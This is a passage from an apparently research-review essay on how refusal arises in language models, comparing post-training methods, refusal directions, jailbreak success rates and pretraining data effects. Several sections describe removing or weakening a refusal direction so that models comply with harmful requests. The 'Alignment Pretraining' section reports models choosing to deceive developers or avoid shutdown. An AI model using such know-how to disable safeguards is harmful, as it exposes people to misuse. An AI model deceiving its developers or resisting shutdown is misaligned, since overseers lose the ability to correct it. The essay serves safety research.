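The effect of removing the direction did change, with a substantially smaller refusal gap after supervised fine-tuning than after DPO or the later stages. All four post-trained versions refused nearly every prompt before the direction was removed, so a lower starting refusal rate can't explain the smaller gap. Preference training may have made the model depend more on a direction it already had, or weakened something else that had supported refusal. The stable rank measurements showed no sign of either change.

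The comparison covers one small model, whose versions differ in data, objective and amount of training, so it can't show which of these mattered. Labunets also points out that the base model could contain some other refusal mechanism that this estimate misses. A base model pretrained on refusal dialogues might give different results.

### Three ways of teaching refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) applied three post-training methods to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was ORPO, a form of preference training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

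To find the parts of each model that drive refusal, the researchers ran the model on a harmful prompt but replaced one component's output with its output on a matched harmless prompt. Each component was either an attention head or a feed-forward block, which processes each token position separately. The researchers then measured how far the swap moved the model's preference from a refusing word to a complying one. An effect of 1 means the swap moved the preference all the way, and a negative effect means the swap made refusal more likely.

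| Model and method | ASR on WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused | Components with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 47.8 per cent | 59.6 per cent | One attention head |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3 per cent | 42.8 per cent | One feed-forward block |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 per cent | 34.4 per cent | Several feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma, supervised | 44.2 per cent | 36.0 per cent | Heads and blocks about equally |
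| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6 per cent | 0.8 per cent | A few feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 per cent | 31.6 per cent | Heads and blocks about equally |
| Qwen, supervised | 35.3 per cent | 62.4 per cent | Feed-forward blocks |
| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6 per cent | 24.0 per cent | Feed-forward blocks |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 per cent | 32.0 per cent | Feed-forward blocks |

The most extreme case was Llama after reasoning training, where swapping the output of a single feed-forward block had an effect of 0.90. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama's most influential component was an attention head with an effect of −0.33, which means it normally worked against refusal. In Gemma after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, by contrast, all the tested components had effects between 0.24 and 0.47.

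Reasoning training also changed the refusal direction. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked partway through the network after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but grew gradually across layers after reasoning training.

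The post-training method clearly matters, but so does the base model. The same supervised fine-tuning left one head dominant in Llama and a nearly even arrangement in Gemma. Those base models differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the difference. The result is still evidence against the idea that post-training creates refusal from scratch.

These results describe how concentrated safety behaviour is in particular components, but behaviour spread across many components can still depend on one direction. If ten blocks all write to the same direction, removing it would cancel all ten contributions. Nguyen and colleagues did not perform directional ablation, so Gemma's evenly spread safety behaviour might be no harder to disable than Llama's.

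The comparison of methods is also less controlled than the researchers describe. They say they held the training data fixed, but ORPO used a different set of 11,179 prompts because it needs paired answers. The Gemma and Qwen models with reasoning training write out their reasoning before they answer, so a direction estimated before the answer may miss the point that determines whether they refuse. The same may be true of extended refusals. Some results are also noisy. When the researchers ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

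### Training that weakens the direction

Post-training can also damage a refusal direction that already works. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found that Dolci, an open collection of preference data, includes examples where the preferred answer complies with an unsafe request. After DPO on this data, Llama and Olmo models complied with more harmful requests than before.

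The researchers tried several ways of protecting refusal during DPO. Data filtering removes the examples that teach the unwanted behaviour. Reward shaping changes the training reward according to how strongly an answer expresses a concept, such as refusal. Activation steering adds the refusal direction to the model's activations during training. To see how each method affected the refusal direction, the researchers added that direction to the trained models at increasing strengths and counted refusals.

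Steering the preferred answers towards refusal backfired, leaving the direction less effective at causing refusals. The effect was smaller but still present when the researchers re-estimated the direction from the trained model. They attribute it to some preferred answers complying with harmful requests. A model trained to produce those answers while being steered towards refusal can learn to resist the steering.

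Steering the rejected answers worked better. Some of them are proper refusals, and if the added direction already accounts for the refusal, training does less to teach the model that refusing is bad. This version preserved a usable direction, as did filtering and reward shaping. Reward shaping also had the best overall results across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones.

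The failed version of steering is a reason to be careful when comparing refusal gaps. If training has taught a model to resist one direction, removing that direction may have little effect, and refusal will look spread out. Bhalla and colleagues tested the direction by adding it, so we can't tell from their curves whether refusal had moved to other directions or become weaker.

### What the pretraining text leaves behind

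Researchers reported in May 2026 that, in base models, the units that later drive refusal already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A model may therefore have much of what it needs to recognise harmful requests long before it learns to decline them.

Pretraining can also leave tendencies that later training does not remove. *Alignment Pretraining* compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the text. The models then chose between a safe action and a tempting unsafe one, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The base model trained without the documents chose the unsafe action 45 per cent of the time, and the one trained with them 9 per cent.

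All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with more than two million example conversations. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the unsafe action 34 per cent of the time, and the other model still only 9 per cent. Without that instruction, the figures were 35 and 13 per cent.

There is little reason to expect refusal to persist in the same way, because post-training targets it directly. Post-training had not targeted the behaviour that persisted, since its safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxic content, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. The evidence is also limited to multiple-choice questions and one pretraining run per condition. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary public model tested for comparison, chose the unsafe action only 8 per cent of the time under the same instruction, so the synthetic documents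 are not the only way to get a low rate.

A model pretrained with extra documents about AI systems behaving badly chose the unsafe action more often than the ordinary model before post-training (51 per cent of the time) but less often after it (21 per cent). The researchers suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, and Li and colleagues made a similar argument about toxic text. However, models that saw such documents only near the end of pretraining chose the unsafe action more than 40 per cent of the time after post-training.

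### The last 500 million tokens

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran the closest test of whether pretraining text affects refusal taught in post-training. They made six copies of OLMo 2 1B from early in pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens, and trained each on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals.

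At that point the web and safety copies differed by only about one point on refusal, general ability and instruction following, and the safety copy was not ahead on any of them. The researchers then gave all the copies the same DPO training on general preference data. They also used reinforcement learning to train the web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both kinds of training reduced refusal, but not equally.

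| Later training and test | Refusal lost, web text last | Refusal lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| DPO, BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| DPO, XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| DPO, overall | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning, overall | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

Both copies reached about 59 per cent accuracy on the arithmetic, so learning less does not explain why the safety copy kept its refusals.

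Protection depended on the kind of text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. Another copy of the model, trained on writing about how AI systems ought to behave, gained no consistent protection, even though that writing contained more explicit refusal language. Examples of harm and criticism of them seem to have protected the model more than the wording of refusals did. However, synthetic educational text also gave partial protection, which is hard to explain by exposure to examples of harm.

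The order of the training data also affected how much refusal DPO removed. In a separate comparison, two copies of the model trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal on AdvBench by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first. The other two tests showed the same pattern.

The effect shrank as the final window became a smaller share of training. After DPO, the safety copy's advantage was about 9 points when the copies split off at 49 billion tokens and 3 points at 504 billion, with wide variation between runs. At 4 trillion tokens, it was about half a point. If the effect depends on the window's share of training, a developer of a full-sized model would need far more safety text than the 219 million unique tokens in the safety corpus, because 1 per cent of a 4-trillion-token run is 40 billion tokens.

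The safety copy also refused harmless requests more often, and a classifier that rated the harmfulness of the answers found at most a weak difference between the two copies. So the safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse more than an ability to tell when refusal was warranted. The researchers repeated the post-training three times, and a test on a second small model, Pythia 1B, gave broadly similar results. The refusal counts don't show whether the more durable refusals depended on more directions in the model's representations.

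### Equal refusals, different internals

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked inside models that behave alike. They started with Qwen1.5 models of three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on 1,000 safe answers, and another on 1,000 harmful answers and then the same safe ones. The copies differed in fine-tuning, not in pretraining, and both ended with attack success rates near zero.

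While the models answered harmful requests, the researchers translated each intermediate activation into the 20 vocabulary items it most favoured. A judge that could not see which model an item came from counted the items that named a harmful goal or a means to one. The copies with earlier harmful training had slightly more of these items, mostly in the middle and later layers. The average gap was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at about 0.1 items out of 20, and peaked at about 0.26 near the middle of the network.

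That is a small difference, and the model may not use these concepts at all. But when Yang and colleagues later trained the copies on the same new harmful examples, those with the earlier exposure began complying sooner. If 1,000 fine-tuning examples can leave a trace that does not show up in refusal rates, pretraining on billions of tokens plausibly can too, though this experiment did not test it.

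### A narrow connection to broad recognition

Most of these findings fit an account in which pretraining builds the features a model uses to recognise harm, and post-training connects those features to refusal. In this account, the connection can be narrow even when the model recognises harm broadly. The account is an inference, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

Suppose pretraining gives a model separate features for violence, fraud and hacking. Post-training then trains one layer to add up the three and write the total along a new direction, and later layers produce a refusal when the total exceeds 3. A request to help with fraud sets the fraud feature to 6 and the other two to 0, so the total is 6 and the model refuses. Removing the new direction sets the total to 0, and the model complies, even though the fraud feature is still at 6 and a probe can read it. If the later layers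 instead read each feature separately, most refusals would survive the removal of any one direction.

This would explain why OLMo 2 has no working refusal direction before supervised fine-tuning, even though base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts. It would also explain why Reblitz-Richardson could stop OLMo-3 from refusing without reducing probe accuracy, and why fine-tuning Zhao and colleagues' models on harmful answers changed their refusals but hardly changed the harmfulness score. Labunets's work on first tokens suggests that the connection between recognising harm and refusing may be narrow partly because refusals that begin alike shift activations in the same direction.

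On this account, pretraining text affects where refusal sits by determining which features post-training can connect to it. Tags or rephrased text may supply more features, but post-training need not use them all. That could be why the model pretrained on safe and rephrased text refused so well in Agnihotri and colleagues' test but lost so many refusals after a single edit.

Pretraining evidently leaves a model with some dispositions as well as knowledge, because recognition of harm does not explain all the evidence. Better recognition should have made Lu and colleagues' model more selective, but after safety text was added at the end of pretraining, it also refused more harmless requests. *Alignment Pretraining* reports what models choose to do, which recognition alone does not explain. The return of harmful compliance after mathematics fine-tuning also suggested that pretraining leaves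 dispositions.

Two findings would count more directly against the account. The first would be that a base model pretrained on refusal dialogues already refuses harmful requests through a direction that post-training leaves unchanged, which would mean that pretraining built the connection itself. The second would be that removing the refusal direction usually destroys a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which would mean that recognition and refusal are not separate in the way the account requires.

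The most informative experiment would vary both pretraining and post-training. Researchers could pretrain one model on a corpus with tags or refusal dialogues and another on a corpus without them. They would then post-train two copies of each model, one with refusals that all open the same way and one with refusals that open differently, and count how many directions must be removed from each of the four resulting models before it stops refusing. The account would gain support if this number depended mainly on the post-training. If it depended mainly on the corpus, the account would be wrong about where the connection comes from.
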